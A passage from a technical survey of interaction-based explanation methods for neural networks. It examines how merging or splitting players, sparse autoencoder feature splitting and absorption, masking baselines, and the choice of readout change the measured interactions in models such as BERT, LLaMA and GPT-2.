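$\varphi(S)$ is better understood as a measure of what the model does with the group as a whole. This explains two results that would be strange if $\varphi(S)$ were a value. Two words that each add 1 to the score and do not interact have $\varphi = 0$ as a pair, if the analyst lists them as two individual effects. Adding a word that has no effect to a group reduces $\varphi$ to zero, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, but leaves the merged player's Shapley value unchanged.

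### Measuring whether a group acts as a unit

Zheng and colleagues turn the distinction between complete and partial overlap into three measures of how far a group acts as one player. Let $J(T) = |I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|$ be the strength of the interactions on $T$. The measure for the whole group is

$$Q(S) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, J(T)}{\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, J(T)}.$$

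It is the share of the group's interaction strength that comes from interactions containing all its members. A value of 1 means that the members only ever act together, and 0 means that they never do. The measure $R'(i)$ is the corresponding share for one member:

$$R'(i) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq S} J(T)/|T|}{\sum_{T \ni i} J(T)/|T|}.$$

The measure $R(i)$ keeps the signs of the interactions. It equals $|U|/(|U|+|V|)$, where $U$ is the part of player $i$'s Shapley value that comes from interactions containing the whole group, and $V$ is the part from all other interactions. Positive and negative interactions can cancel within each part, so $R$ and $R'$ can differ considerably.

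In the sentiment game, with plain dividends as the interactions, "not good" has $Q = 0.53$, "very good" has 0.33 and "not very" has 0.13. This ranking makes sense because "not" mainly reverses "good" and has no dividend with "very". Merging can hide information even when $Q$ is high. Merging "not" and "good" reduces the total absolute strength from 12 to 4, and the reader no longer sees that "good" alone would add 3.

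Zheng and colleagues tested the measures by training small neural networks to reproduce 20 functions. Each function was a weighted sum of products of on/off inputs, so its interactions and their dividends were known in advance. They compared three kinds of groups: those that the true interactions always contained whole, those that some interactions contained whole and others only in part, and those that no interaction contained whole.

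| Group | Average $R$ | Average $R'$ | Average $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always whole | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Sometimes whole | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Never whole | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

By definition, $Q$ is 1 for the first kind of group, which is a partnership, and 0 for the last kind. The results therefore show that the networks had learned the functions well and that the method recovered their interactions. They do not show whether $Q$ identifies useful groups in a model with unknown interactions.

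Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to judge film reviews, and selected ten words per sentence as players. In a review that praises "the mesmerizing performances of the leads", the pair "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 on BERT-large and 0.746 on LLaMA. In another review, they chose the pair "rivaling blair", which splits the film name "Blair Witch". On BERT-large, this pair had a $Q$ of 0.425, with $R$ values of 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair". They conclude that the models treat "mesmerizing performances" as a unit and that "rivaling blair" is an unfaithful group.

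Some of the printed $Q$ values are inconsistent with the printed $R'$ values. By the definitions, $Q$ must be the harmonic mean of the members' $R'$ values. This holds for "rivaling blair", where $R'$ is 0.391 and 0.466, but not for "mesmerizing performances". The $R'$ values for that phrase are 0.682 and 0.685 on BERT-large and 0.652 and 0.739 on LLaMA, which would make $Q$ about 0.68 and 0.69 respectively. With these corrected values, the order of the two phrases stays the same, but the gap between them is smaller than in the printed figures.

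A more serious difficulty is that $Q$ has no obvious neutral level. If all 1,023 nonempty sets of ten players had equally strong interactions, no pair would be special, and every pair would have a $Q$ of about 0.445. By that standard, "rivaling blair" is an ordinary pair. If only sets of up to three players had interactions, again of equal strength, every pair would score about 0.18, and "rivaling blair" would look like a fairly tight unit. The neutral level also depends on group size. With equal interactions on all sets, a triple would score 0.20, compared with about 0.445 for a pair. Comparing each phrase with the other 44 pairs among the same ten words would deal with this without further evaluations of the model.

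$Q$ also depends on how the optimiser splits the scores into ANDs and ORs. For "funny" and "clever", the penalty was the same whether the same scores were described as two individual effects or as one AND and one OR of the pair. The first description gives the pair a $Q$ of 0, meaning that the words never act as a unit, and the second gives it a $Q$ of 1, meaning that they always do. Such ties were less of a concern in the toy functions than they are for a real model, because each input set in the toy functions had at most one product.

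Zheng and colleagues report similar contrasts for image classifiers, where regions that make up a horse's head scored higher than randomly chosen regions. They also studied KataGo, an open-source Go program, treating ten stones as the players and holding the rest of the board fixed. Some of the groups they found did not match the judgement of the five expert Go players they hired. They suggest that these groups may be patterns people have not yet noticed, but they did not check whether the groups predict anything about the course of a game. The mismatch could also come from the choice of ten stones or the split into ANDs and ORs.

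An analyst can test whether a phrase is a partnership without listing any interactions. The test compares the score when part of the phrase is masked with the score when the whole phrase is masked, in several different contexts. If the two scores always agree, the phrase's remaining words have no effect without the masked ones, and merging the phrase loses no information. If they differ, the size of the difference shows how much of the model's response the merged game leaves out. The test uses only the value function, so its result does not depend on how the analyst divides the scores between ANDs and ORs.

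## Splitting players and redundant copies

Splitting, the reverse of merging, replaces one player with several that the analyst can switch on or off separately, as when a word is split into word pieces or a larger dictionary covers one concept with several features. The merging rule gives the coarse game's dividends from those of the fine game, but the reverse calculation has no unique answer.

### The coarse game does not determine the fine one

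The games $v = z_1 z_2$ and $v' = \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2)$ on players 1 and 2 are both worth 0 when both players are absent and 1 when both are present. Merging the players therefore turns them into the same one-player game, even though $v$ has a single interaction of order 2 and $v'$ has none. The original games differ only on the two coalitions that contain exactly one player, which don't exist in the merged game.

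In the rain sentence, splitting "raining" into two pieces doubles the number of coalitions from 64 to 128. The word-level scores do not constrain the scores of the 64 new coalitions.

The coarse game's top order is a lower limit on the fine game's, because merging can't raise the order. No stronger statement holds. The fine game can have the same top order as the coarse one if one piece of each word carries the word's whole effect and the other pieces do nothing. It can also have an interaction among all the pieces, as long as other dividends cancel it after merging.

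Finding no interaction among words does not rule out interaction among word pieces, even across word boundaries. For example, if "rain" has a dividend of 1 with "cats" and "ing" has a dividend of −1 with "cats", the two add up to zero in the word-level game, and "raining" and "cats" appear not to interact.

### Three kinds of split

In the simplest splits, the pieces affect the score only through a function that replaces the old player's variable $y$. This function is 0 when all $k$ pieces are absent and 1 when all are present.

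If the pieces add up, the function is $y = \tfrac1k\sum_i z_i$. A score that rises with the length of a text behaves this way. If all the pieces are needed, as in an idiom, the function is $y = \prod_i z_i$. If the pieces can replace each other, it is $y = 1 - \prod_i (1 - z_i)$. An example is a review that contains "boring" twice, when one occurrence is enough for the model. For a player worth 1 by itself, the three splits give:

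| Pieces | Top order | Nonzero dividends | Total absolute strength | Loss when one piece is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add up | 1 | $k$ | 1 | $1/k$ |
| all needed | $k$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| replace each other | $k$ | $2^k-1$ | $2^k-1$ | 0 |

The dividends in the last row alternate in sign with the size of the set, as in any OR. The last column shows a way to tell the splits apart with only one extra evaluation per piece.

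If the old player belonged to larger interactions, the same function replaces $y$ in each product. An interaction of order $s$ stays at order $s$ if the function is additive in the pieces and otherwise rises to $s - 1 + k$.

A split can also move credit between players. In a two-player AND, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2. Splitting A into two pieces gives:

| Pieces of A | Nonzero dividends | A's pieces together | B |
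|---|---|---|---|
| add up | 1/2 for each piece with B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all needed | 1 for all three | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| replace each other | 1 for each piece with B, −1 for all three | 1/3 | 2/3 |

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) analyses the case where all pieces are needed, because a data provider could register under several names to raise its payment. With $k$ names, the provider's share is $k/(k+1)$, a gain of $(k-1)/(2(k+1))$ that approaches 1/2 as $k$ grows. The paper proves that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value of the submitted names and resist such splits. The same arithmetic applies when a tokenizer splits a word, although there is no intent to cheat. A word split into four necessary pieces gets 4/5 of the effect it shares with its partner, compared with 1/2 when it is whole.

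Redundant copies have the opposite effect. A copy completes the AND only if B arrives before all the copies, which happens in $1/(k+1)$ of the orders, so their Shapley values sum to $1/(k+1)$. The Banzhaf value gives the pieces the same total, $k/2^k$, whether all of them are needed or any one is enough.

Splitting a player into necessary pieces can also lower the scores between other players, while splitting it into redundant copies can raise them. Splitting "raining" lowered the score between "cats" and "dogs". In an AND of A, B and C, splitting A into two redundant copies raises the Shapley interaction score of B and C from 1/2 to 2/3. Repeating a word in a prompt can therefore strengthen the reported interaction between two other words.

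### Redundant copies

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, point out that a player can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are present. In their example, three variables form a chain, each equal to the one before it plus noise, and the outcome depends directly only on the third. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although the first two variables add nothing once the third is known. They replace the average contribution with the smallest contribution in any context, and keep a player only if that minimum is above zero.

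Exact copies show a limit of this rule. Each of two copies adds nothing when the other is present, so both have a minimum of zero, but dropping both would remove the whole effect. The rule suits a search for variables that nothing else can replace.

When every piece is needed, each piece also has a minimum of zero, because one piece alone adds nothing, even though masking any of them destroys the effect. Zheng and Raskutti rule this case out with a condition called null monotonicity, which requires that a player that adds nothing in one context also adds nothing in any larger one. They consider the condition plausible for dictionary features because they assume, without measuring it, that such features combine almost additively. Near-additivity can fail even when a single feature is cut in two.

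### One direction cut in half

Suppose a dictionary feature adds a vector of length 1 to a network's activations, and let $h$ be the length along that direction. An analyst replaces the feature with two players that each add half of the vector, so $h = \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2)$. The interaction between the halves depends on what the network does next:

| Next step | Neither half | One half | Both halves | Dividend of each half | Dividend of the pair |
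|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\max(h-0.5,\,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\min(h,\,0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The function $\max(h-0.5, 0)$ is an ordinary ReLU unit with a bias of −0.5, and it turns the halves into a pure AND with weight 0.5. It also breaks null monotonicity, since a half adds nothing alone but adds 0.5 when the other half is present. The function $\min(h, 0.5)$ turns the same halves into an OR. If the whole feature is one player, each function gives a single effect of 0.5 and no interaction. The two functions sum to $h$, so their interactions cancel if a later layer weights both equally.

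For any next step $f$, the dividend of the pair is

$$f(1) - 2f(\tfrac12) + f(0).$$

The dividend is positive if the network's response to the feature is convex and negative if it is concave. It reflects a real property of the network, but that property is the curvature of the response to one feature. The analyst could get the same number without a second player by running the network with the feature at half strength.

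Splitting into more pieces changes the dividends again. With four quarters and the ReLU unit, every pair has a dividend of 0, every triple has 0.25 and the full set has −0.5. A ReLU puts no limit on the order of interactions, but if $f$ is a polynomial of degree $d$, the order never exceeds $d$, because $h^d$ contains products of at most $d$ pieces.

### Features that split across inputs

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. Training penalises the weights, so most features have a weight of zero on any given input. The dictionary size is the number of features.

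A feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example from a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

Such features fire on different inputs. On a given token, the inactive one already has a weight of zero, so masking it to zero changes nothing. The game on that token has the same active players as before, apart from the split feature's new name, and every interaction keeps its order if the narrower feature has the same effect on the network. Counts across inputs do change. If two interacting features each split into three, one recurring pair can become nine pairs, each recurring less often.

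*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. The dictionary grew 128-fold, but the number of features that fired on an average input rose only from 35.2 to 43.9. This suggests that the pieces of a split usually don't fire together, since the number would probably have risen much more if they did.

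However, the average combines two opposite changes. When Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, adding features with new information raised the number of features that fired, while swapping groups of similar features lowered it on average. So some features may still split into ones that fire together, even though the net increase was small.

The extra features also lower the density of interactions. The smallest dictionary contains about 295,000 pairs of features and the largest about 4.8 billion, but the number of pairs that fire together on an average input rises only from roughly 600 to 940.

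Splitting also does not prove that the model itself makes finer distinctions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from only two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalty weights. Makelov and colleagues also found a binary property in GPT-2 Small that was spread over at least ten features, which fired on mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these features have different roles in the network.

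In simple cases, a strong enough penalty can stop the measured feature count from growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks on parity tasks where the number of meaningful features was known to be limited. The count levelled off under moderate penalties but kept rising under the weakest one.

### Absorption as merging

Chanin and colleagues also identified feature absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another. They built toy data from four features and trained a dictionary of the same size. When the features fired independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature, the child, could fire only together with another, the parent, the dictionary's parent feature stayed inactive whenever the child was present. The dictionary's child feature then pointed in the sum of the two directions. This let one active dictionary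 feature represent both, which lowered the penalty without reducing accuracy.

In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. Shi and colleagues report that switching off the "short" feature on that token reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature.

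Absorption merges "starts with S" and "short" into one player on one token and leaves "starts with S" as a separate player on others. Any interaction between the two concepts becomes part of the merged player's effect, so interaction orders measured with the same dictionary may not be comparable across tokens. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, more often in larger and sparser ones. A benchmark that Shi and colleagues review showed the same trend between about 4,000 and 65,000 features, except in Matryoshka dictionaries, which consist of nested dictionaries of several sizes trained together.

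Larger dictionaries can also merge independent concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so only one fires. Any interaction between "blue" and "square" then disappears from the list.

As evidence that this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as science, famous people and "German". The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. This result is about geometry and doesn't show that masking the "Einstein" feature has the same effect as masking those parts.

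Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out the limit of this process. If two features with different directions fire on an input, a single feature aligned with their sum can replace them at a lower penalty, because the sum is shorter than their two lengths added together. With enough features available, one optimal dictionary has a feature for each datapoint. Every input then has a single active player and no interactions, whatever the network computes. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, as the 44 active features in GPT-2 show, but moving toward it with a larger dictionary could make interactions look simpler without any change in the model.

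### Features that fire together

The halved direction matters when several features fire on the same input and share one direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) offers this as a possible reason that a smaller share of features passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, whose dictionary was half the size. A larger dictionary might rebuild one feature as a sum of several, each with a scaled-down effect. The argument is algebraic, and the paper does not count such cases.

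The usual penalty gives little reason to expect a feature to split into exact halves, because one feature with a weight of 1 has the same total weight as two parallel features with weights of 1/2. A penalty on the number of active features favours the single feature.

Partial absorption can also produce this result. Shi and colleagues restate Chanin and colleagues' proof with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. When parent and child are both present, the parent feature supplies $1-\delta$ of the parent's direction and the child feature supplies $\delta$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. At $\delta = \tfrac12$, the "starts with S" feature supplies half of its own direction and the "short" feature supplies the other half.

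If the network applies $\max(h-0.5, 0)$ to that direction, the dividend of the two features is the smaller of $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\min(h, 0.5)$, the dividend has the same size but is negative. The size of the reported interaction therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as $\delta$ increases, even though the network, the token and the reconstruction stay the same.

The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, which favours complete absorption within this family of dictionaries. Dorrell's theory also implies that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only when another one does, unless their directions coincide. Dorrell checked about 3,700 features in a GPT-2 dictionary on the kind of text used to train it and found no pair that broke this condition. Such pairs did appear in French, German and computer code, so interactions between parent and child features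 are a greater concern when an analyst applies a dictionary to unfamiliar text. The check detects only strict dependence, so a child that sometimes fires strongly without its parent can pass.

Chanin and colleagues' absorption rates don't measure how often the pieces of a split feature fire together. Their method counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect. It misses cases where the main feature is weakly active or several features absorb it together, which are the cases in which a split could create interactions on a single input.

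Even a large group of overlapping features need not interact. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary that used 593 features for one high-variance direction, while a dictionary trained on the network's behaviour used two. At tokens after the first, changing that direction had no effect on the network's output, so the features that split it have zero dividends there, however many of them fire.

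## Selecting players, masking the rest and choosing the score

Merging and splitting change how finely an analyst divides the input, but every part of the input still belongs to a player. Most experiments use only a few parts as players, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added player. A text of 30 words has more than a billion coalitions if every word is a player, but only 1,024 if ten words are. The analyst then has to decide what happens to the other words, what replaces an absent player and which number from the model to use as the score. Each of these decisions can change the ranking of the interactions.

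### Keeping the other units or masking them

Let $W$ be the set of units that do not play. If the analyst keeps all of them in the input, a coalition $S$ of players has the value $v(S \cup W)$. The dividend formula, applied to these values, gives the joint effect of $S$ in the context $W$. As with any joint effect, this is a sum of the original dividends, so the new dividend of $S$ is

$$a_{W}(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq W} a(S \cup R).$$

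Higher-order interactions fold into lower-order ones, because a set with some members in $W$ now counts only its members outside $W$.

If the analyst instead masks $W$ in every coalition, the dividends of the remaining sets do not change, and every interaction that involves a unit in $W$ disappears. In a three-player AND, for example, masking player 3 makes every coalition worth 0, whereas keeping player 3 always present leaves a two-player AND between players 1 and 2, so the order falls from 3 to 2.

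The two choices hide different things:

| Game on five players | One player always present | One player always absent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND of four | 0 for every coalition |
| OR | 1 for every coalition | OR of four |
| Parity | 1 minus the parity of four | parity of four |

Masking the features that aren't players removes effects that depend on those features, while leaving them visible removes effects that they already produce by themselves. In the review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", leaving "disappointing" visible makes "boring" look irrelevant, because "disappointing" already makes the review negative.

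The background can also reverse an effect. In the sentiment game with "not", "very" and "good", suppose that only "very" and "good" are players:

| "Not" | Dividend of "very" | Dividend of "good" | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| always absent | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| always present | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Each dividend of the full game contributes to only one dividend of the smaller game, so leaving units out, like merging them, can't raise the highest order, the number of nonzero dividends or their total absolute strength. If a study finds an interaction among six players, the full game must have one of order 6 or more. The full game may still have interactions of much higher order when a study finds none above order 3.

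Sumiyasu and colleagues ran MoXI in two ways, adding patches to a fully masked image and removing patches from the complete image to lower the classifier's confidence. When adding patches, MoXI picked parts of the background as well as the object, such as the sea around a duck. When removing them, it mostly picked the object. A likely reason is that patches of sea are redundant, so one adds information to a fully masked image, but removing it hardly matters while others are visible.

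### How studies choose their players

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* includes a shortcut for long inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues first picked out the words with the highest individual attributions, then computed interactions among only those words. They got the individual attributions from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and they mention Shapley values as an alternative. In describing the shortcut, they don't specify whether the other words stay in the text.

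A filter of this kind can discard strong interactions. In the quotation-mark example, each mark has a Shapley value of $1 - \tfrac22 = 0$, so a filter based on Shapley values would drop both, although the score depends on them. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that in "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" had almost no effect by itself but interacted strongly with "crisp", apparently because "A" marks the start of the review. A filter based on each word's individual effect would have missed this interaction.

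Studies of language models often choose ten words as players and leave the rest unmasked. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) used texts of at least 30 words from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Ten meaningful words in each text were players, and the others were never masked. Each dividend is therefore a sum of at least $2^{20}$, or about a million, dividends of the full game. An effect that needs two of the players and six background words counts as an interaction of order 2. The experiment also left out texts in which the ten words together raised the score too little, and those for which the model predicted a word such as "the" or "a". Zheng and colleagues also chose ten words per sentence, and some experiments on dictionary features used only the top 16 as players.

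The number of players also limits the order of the interactions. With ten players, the highest possible order is 10, however the model uses the words that aren't players.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, used two games for the same kind of image. They divided an early layer of an image classifier into 25 blocks. To count interactions, they used the ten blocks with the largest average activation as players and never masked the other 15. To check the conditions of their sparsity theorem, they merged neighbouring blocks into 12 pairs and kept the last block single, which gave 13 players that together covered all 25 blocks.

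The conditions require the classifier's average score to rise steadily and smoothly as the number of visible players increases. But showing that they hold in the 13-player game doesn't show that they hold in the ten-player game. With 15 blocks always visible, the classifier may already be confident before any player is present, so its average score may follow a different curve. Zhang, Ren and Lou could have tested the ten-player game directly, because they had already measured all 1,024 of its coalitions to compute the interactions.

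Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how small changes to the background affect interactions. Their players were the words of a multiple-choice question and its options. The template around them, such as "Answers:" and "A.", was always present, but they varied it slightly, for example by writing "ANSWERS" in capitals. In one question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" moved only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

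When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and at most 6.8% kept both their sign and approximate size. When the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions still reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning.

If the template's words are the background $W$, the formula for $a_W(S)$ implies that changing them affects the dividend of $S$ only through interactions between $S$ and the template. The results would then mean that many of the reported interactions also depend on words outside the list of players, so their true order is higher than reported. Some of the instability could instead come from the split into ANDs and ORs that Qin and colleagues used, since that split need not be unique. Repeating the comparison with plain dividends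 would separate the two explanations.

Keeping a background of 20 other words also has the advantage of making the model's input closer to ordinary text. If the ten words were the whole text, most masked versions would be fragments, because only 56 of the 1,024 coalitions contain eight or more words.

### What replaces an absent player

A player is a unit together with its replacement. If the unit already equals its replacement, masking it leaves the input unchanged, so every set that contains it has a dividend of 0. With zero as the baseline, a black pixel therefore never has an effect, even if the classifier relies on that part of the image being dark.

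For other units, the interaction depends on the replacement. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In half of the training examples both are 0, and in the other half both are 2. The analyst wants to explain the output of 4 for the input (2, 2):

| Replacement for absent values | Value of the empty coalition | Dividend of $x_1$ | Dividend of $x_2$ | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
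| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| the training mean, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| values from a random training example | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| values from a random example that matches the present value | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the rows with random examples, $v(S)$ is the average output over the possible replacements. Every row adds up to 4, but the interaction ranges from −2 to 4, and in the last row the top order is 1 instead of 2. Earlier, recoding a player's two states preserved the top order because the value of each coalition stayed the same. A new baseline changes those values, so the top order can change too.

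Gevaert and Saeys classify attribution methods by three choices: the behaviour to explain, how to remove features and how to combine the results. Occlusion replaces removed features with a single baseline. KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, draws replacements without regard to the values that are present, while conditional SHAP draws replacements consistent with them. Some methods retrain the model without the absent features, so each coalition's score comes from a different model.

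The conditional method keeps the inputs realistic, but it mixes the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. In the table, it gives a negative interaction because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training, so once one is present, the other adds no information. The model multiplies them, and the negative sign would mislead someone who wants to know about that multiplication.

Replacing masked inputs causes similar problems in images and text. Sumiyasu and colleagues warn that filling a masked region with a fixed colour can add a new feature to the picture. For vision transformers, they instead block the network's attention to the masked patches. Zhang, Ren and Lou mask part of a three-dimensional object by moving its points to the object's centre, so parts near the centre move less than parts at the edge.

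In language models, a fixed vector often replaces the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, say this vector represents a "no-information state". But the network still computes something from it, and researchers have to test whether the result is neutral. Two models with different embeddings also need different vectors, so comparing their interactions also compares their masks.

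*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) tests different baselines on networks that classify small graphs. It reports that scores varied far more between coalitions when every masked feature was set to 1 (a standard deviation of about 6.5) than when the mean was used (about 0.2). The paper's method also estimated pair interactions less accurately with the all-ones baseline, at 0.72 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.87 for the mean or zero. The paper calls its Shapley values "robust to the choice of baseline", but the test compares each estimate with the exact values for the same baseline. It therefore shows that the method works for several games, not that those games have similar Shapley values or interactions.

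### Combinations that never occur

Some coalitions correspond to inputs that never occur in the data. An analyst who uses only real data has no score for them, so several lists of interactions can fit the available scores equally well. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, study this problem for functional ANOVA, which uses the data distribution to divide a model's output into individual effects and interactions.

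In one example, two on/off variables are always equal in the data. An analyst can attribute the change in the prediction when both are on rather than off to the first variable, the second, or their interaction, and the predictions are the same for all real inputs.

In another example, the two variables are never on together. The data determine the score when neither is on and when only one is on, but the interaction of the pair can be any number. Ferrere and colleagues call the list without the interaction canonical because it is the simplest. In the sentiment game, anyone who had never seen the phrase "not good" and chose the simplest list would add the two words' individual scores and predict 2, while the model gives −3.

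Impossible combinations can also come from the choice of players. Analysts often encode a colour column with the values red, green and blue as three on/off inputs. Exactly one of them is on in every real row, so only three of the eight combinations occur. Any function of colour is then a sum of three individual effects. An interaction between "red" and "blue" can only come from an input that is both at once, and Ferrere and colleagues call such interactions fictitious.

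Masking avoids the ambiguity by evaluating the model on every combination, including impossible ones. The dividends are then unique, but some describe how the model responds to inputs it was never meant to handle. These additional interactions are useful for predicting how the model will behave on strange inputs, but may be irrelevant to explaining its decisions on ordinary ones.

Ferrere and colleagues prefer low-order terms and add larger sets only if the smaller ones can't express the function on the observed data. A mushroom dataset with 22 variables has about $10^{14}$ possible combinations, of which only 8,124 occur. Individual effects, using 86 terms, reproduced the classifier's output on the observed cases almost perfectly. This is evidence of simple behaviour on those mushrooms, because 86 terms can't fit 8,124 arbitrary numbers. It is little guide to the model's interaction order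 on the remaining combinations. Individual effects explained only 0.3% of the variation in the output of a network that classifies poker hands, so the method doesn't make every model look simple.

### Probabilities, log-odds and other readouts

The choice of readout can create or remove interactions even when the players and the masking rule stay the same. Suppose that each player doubles the score, so that $v(S) = 2^{|S|}$. The dividend of a set of $s$ players is

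$$a(S) = \sum_{t=0}^{s} \binom{s}{t}(-1)^{s-t}\,2^t = (2-1)^s = 1.$$

In the game $v(S) = 2^{|S|}$, every set has a dividend of 1, including the full set, so the game has the highest possible order and density. But $\log_2 v(S) = |S|$ is a game of order 1, in which each player adds 1. With ten players, the same model therefore has 1,023 individual effects and interactions when the score is $v$, but only ten individual effects and no interactions when the score is $\log_2 v$.

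The choice between probabilities and log-odds has a similar effect. Suppose that each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. There is no interaction in log-odds, but the probabilities depend on the starting point:

| Log-odds with neither word | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
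| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Even if the effects of two words add in log-odds, in probabilities the words seem to reinforce each other when they move the model onto the steep part, and seem redundant when they move it onto the flat part. Conversely, if each word adds 0.2 to a probability that starts at 0.5, the pair has no interaction in probabilities but a dividend of about 0.5 in log-odds.

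Most of the studies in this section use log-odds. One argument for this choice is that independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds under Bayes' rule, so an interaction means that the model does something other than add the evidence. But log-odds exaggerate changes near certainty. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than either word in the table does, although few users would notice the difference. Someone who cares about the model's decisions may therefore prefer probabilities.

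Zhang, Ren and Lou allow the score to be either the log-odds of the target class or its logit, the raw score that the classifier gives to that class. With more than two classes, the two can give different interactions. Take three classes whose logits all start at 0. One word raises the logit of the second class by 3, another raises that of the third class by 3, and neither affects the first. The first class's logit therefore has no interactions, but its log-odds also depend on the other two logits. They fall from −0.69 with neither word to −3.05 with either word alone and −3.69 with both, so the pair has a dividend of 1.71. Such effects are likely to be common in next-word prediction, which has thousands of classes.

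Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the ranking of scores. If a rescaled score has order 1, each player always changes it by the same amount and in the same direction. A rescaling that preserves the ranking can't change whether a player raises or lowers the score. So if a player raises the original score in one context and lowers it in another, no such rescaling removes the interaction. In the sentiment game, "good" raises the score from 0 to 3 by itself but lowers it from −1 to −3 after "not", so the interaction between the two words isn't just an effect of the scale.

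When an answer has several tokens, the analyst must also choose how to combine their scores. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) adds up the tokens' log-odds, each computed with the earlier answer tokens in place. The dividends also add up across tokens, so an interaction that favours one token and disfavours another can cancel out. Because the earlier answer tokens are never masked, a model whose answer is "New York" may confidently predict "York" after "New" even when the analyst masks most of the prompt.

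Other methods use the model's error as the score, which can create interactions that the model's output doesn't have. For example, if a model adds $c_1$ for one player and $c_2$ for another, its output has no interaction, but its squared error $(y - c_1z_1 - c_2z_2)^2$ has a pair dividend of $2c_1c_2$.

### What to state alongside an interaction order

To make an interaction order interpretable, a report has to state:

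- what the players are, and how the analyst grouped smaller units into them
- how many units played, how the analyst chose them, and whether the others stayed in the input
- what replaced an absent player, and whether the resulting inputs resemble real data
- which readout served as the score, including the class or token it refers to
- whether the interactions are dividends, AND-OR terms, Fourier coefficients or scores from an index, and any order cap
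- how small an interaction had to be to count as zero

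## Neurons, rotated directions and dictionary features as players

Players can also be inside the network. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The numbers are the values of individual neurons, but an analyst can describe the same vector with other directions, such as the principal components of the data or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each description gives a different list of players, and the interactions can change even when the input, the readout and the network stay the same.

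### From directions to players

Let $h$ be the activation vector at one layer and one token. The analyst writes it as a fixed part plus one contribution for each player:

$$h = h_0 + \sum_{i \in N} \delta_i.$$

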